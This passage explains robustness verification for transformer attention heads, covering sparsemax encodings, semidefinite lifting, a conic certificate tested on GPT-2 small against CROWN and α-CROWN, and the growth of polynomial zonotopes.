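Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that avoids exponentials. It returns the non-negative weights with sum one that are closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. For two tokens, the first weight is (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Scores of 0.3 and 0 give weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and a token whose score leads by 1 or more gets all the attention. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so it can be represented exactly using binary variables for which tokens have positive weight. With this encoding, the products are the only nonlinear operations left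 in the head. As Ataei notes, *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses mixed-integer programming to find exact worst cases for sparsemax attention.

Ataei used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute reference values only for small synthetic softmax heads. These heads attended to two to four tokens of eight coordinates each, with queries and keys of four coordinates. Even at this size, he set time limits of 300 seconds for small perturbations and 90 seconds for larger ones. For GPT-2 heads with a varying query, he used local search, which finds bad inputs but can't prove that no worse one exists.

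### Lifting products into a matrix

Lifting replaces each product of two variables by a new variable, and then constrains the new variables jointly. In the running example with x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + t, let Y stand for t². The product becomes 1 + 3t + 2Y, which is linear in t and Y. Now arrange the variables in a matrix:

| | 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | t |
| **t** | t | Y |

Lifting requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Here, that is equivalent to Y ≥ t². Together with Y ≤ 1, this condition gives the exact range of the product, [−0.125, 6]. The bounds on the sum (1 + 2t)(1 + t) + (1 − 2t)(1 + t) are also exact, because the terms 2Y and −2Y cancel.

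With more variables, the matrix has one row and one column for each, and every entry represents the product of its row variable and its column variable. The matrix of an actual input has rank one. That condition isn't convex, so the relaxation drops it and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This gives a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

The joint constraint removes the factor of 64 from the earlier attention score. Let u and w be the perturbations of the query and the key, each of length at most ρ. Write U_h for the entry that represents u_h², W_h for w_h² and P_h for u_h·w_h. The sum of the U_h is at most ρ², and so is the sum of the W_h. Positive semidefiniteness requires

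2|P_h| ≤ U_h + W_h

for every coordinate. Adding these inequalities over all 64 coordinates shows that the sum of the P_h is at most ρ², which is the true maximum of the residual.

Over boxes, lifting is usually inexact but still much tighter. For the four-variable cycle

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂

on [−1, 1], the true maximum is 2, the termwise envelopes give 4, and lifting gives 2√2, or about 2.83. In the example with 16 queries, 16 keys and signs from a Hadamard matrix, the termwise bound was 256, while lifting gives at most 64. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that the lifted bound on any weighted sum of query-key products over boxes centred at zero is less than 1.783 times the true maximum. The termwise bounds have no such constant limit.

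### The conic certificate

Ataei applies lifting to a whole attention head, using one matrix to link the scores to the values. The matrix's variables are the attention weights and the token perturbations. The query-key products are linear in the entries that pair one token's perturbation with another's. The output is linear in the weights and in the entries that pair each weight with its own token's perturbation.

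The softmax needs separate constraints. Let t_j be the logarithm of weight a_j, which equals the score s_j minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The condition a_j ≥ e^(t_j) is convex, and solvers can represent it exactly with the exponential cone. The opposite condition isn't convex, so a chord of the exponential bounds a_j from above. The program also requires the weights to sum to one and includes the lifted form of (a_j − l_j)(h_j − a_j) ≥ 0, where l_j and h_j are the lower and upper bounds on a_j. On synthetic heads with this last constraint, reducing the perturbation tenfold reduced the error about a hundredfold. With a weaker constraint in its place, the error fell only by a factor of about 13 to 22.

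Ataei proves that the error is at most the sum of three terms, each of which shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. The first comes from the chord above the exponential. It counts only tokens whose values can exceed the output, since extra attention to any other token cannot raise the output. The second comes from the products of query and key perturbations, and disappears when the query is fixed. The third comes from the products of the weights with the value perturbations. A verifier can compute all three before solving the program and use them to check whether the solve is worthwhile. The order of the error cannot be improved for this relaxation, because the error on a two-token example shrinks only quadratically.

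The guarantee is useful for small perturbations. The error terms are no longer small once the scores can change by about one unit and several tokens have comparable attention weights.

Numerical solvers are a further risk because they stop at approximate solutions and can return a number slightly below the true bound. This happened at least 230 times in a preliminary run on 60,154 semidefinite programs. Ataei therefore corrects the solver's output with a bound that holds even for approximate solutions and allows for rounding.

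### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei compared the certificate with CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts. Both baselines use the one-operation softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. In every comparison, the head read from the fifth token and attended to five tokens. All five tokens varied, except in the fixed-query tests, where the fifth stayed fixed. The table gives the certificate's median error as a percentage of the output's possible range, and the median factor by which each baseline's error exceeds the certificate's.

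| Perturbation relative to token length | Error, query fixed | CROWN | α-CROWN | Error, query varying | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | – | – | 0.9% | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.9% | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.8% | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 9.8% | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| 2% | 4.8% | 4.7 | 4.0 | – | – | – |

The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. Errors are measured against the exact worst case when the query is fixed, and against the worst input that local search found when the query varies. If a worse input exists, every method's true error is smaller by the same amount, so the certificate's relative advantage is larger than the table shows.

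With a fixed query, the advantage over CROWN hardly changes with the perturbation size, because both errors shrink at about the same rate. They differ by a roughly constant factor, as one would expect if CROWN adds up separate maxima that cannot all occur together. The advantage is much larger with a varying query, which is consistent with a benefit from bounding the query-key products jointly, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those products.

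The certificate is far slower than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, and α-CROWN, which took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. It took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. For heads that attended to 9 and 13 tokens, the medians with a varying query rose to 115 and 382 seconds. At 382 seconds each, certifying all 144 heads once, in one output direction, would take about 15 hours. With 13 tokens, the matrix covers 2,509 variables, even after Ataei reduces each token from 768 coordinates to the 192 that the head uses. He also describes a sparser version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but he didn't measure how much accuracy it loses.

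A verifier can combine splitting with lifting. At a perturbation of 1% on one prompt, splitting the scores and solving 24 semidefinite programs per head reduced the median gap between the certificate and the worst input found from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. Splitting the scores cannot remove the error from the query-key products, so a small part of the gap may remain however many splits the verifier makes.

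A certificate that takes much less computation performed surprisingly well at larger perturbations. It starts from the weights at the middle of the score intervals, then moves attention from the tokens with the lowest possible values to those with the highest, within the limits the intervals allow. This ignores dependence between weights and values, so its error shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation. With a varying query, its median error was 21% at a perturbation of 0.2%, slightly worse than CROWN's 19%. At 1%, its error was 27%, while CROWN's was 217%. Part of this advantage comes from the score intervals, which Ataei computes by lifting. The rest of the calculation takes 1.4 seconds for a million tokens.

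All these results concern single heads whose input tokens vary independently in balls, so they don't give a certified radius for a whole transformer. There, earlier layers make the tokens that reach a later head depend on one another, and the verifier must also carry the bounds through layer normalisation and the feed-forward parts. Treating the tokens as independent would be sound but would discard that dependence. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

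### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope keeps products of noise symbols as separate terms instead of bounding them with a new symbol. In the running example with independent factors, it keeps the term 2ε₁ε₂, so the product is exact. Sums and products of these polynomials are also polynomials, so neither operation introduces error.

The drawback of polynomial zonotopes is the number of terms they can need. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) use them in *Learning from Uncertain Data* to train linear regression models on data with unknown errors. Each step of gradient descent multiplies uncertain parameters by uncertain data, so the size of the exact representation grows exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore replace the polynomial with an ordinary zonotope at every step and merge symbols to limit its size. In one of their examples, the added error made the zonotope keep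 growing instead of settling. They had to design a special merging rule to guarantee convergence for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters.

In attention, the number of terms would grow rapidly with depth. Suppose an adversary perturbs the 256 coordinates of one word. A first-layer score can then be a polynomial of degree 2 with up to 33,153 terms. The softmax isn't a polynomial, so the verifier must approximate it. Even if the approximation is linear in the scores, multiplying the weights by the values produces polynomials of degree 3, with up to 2.9 million terms for each output coordinate. A second attention layer would raise the degree to 9 and the maximum number of terms to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. DeepT's precise variant avoids this growth by immediately replacing the symbol products with an interval.

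A verifier that stores products exactly must still find their range. This remains hard because the score in the maximum-cut construction is already an exact polynomial in symbols that range over [−1, 1].
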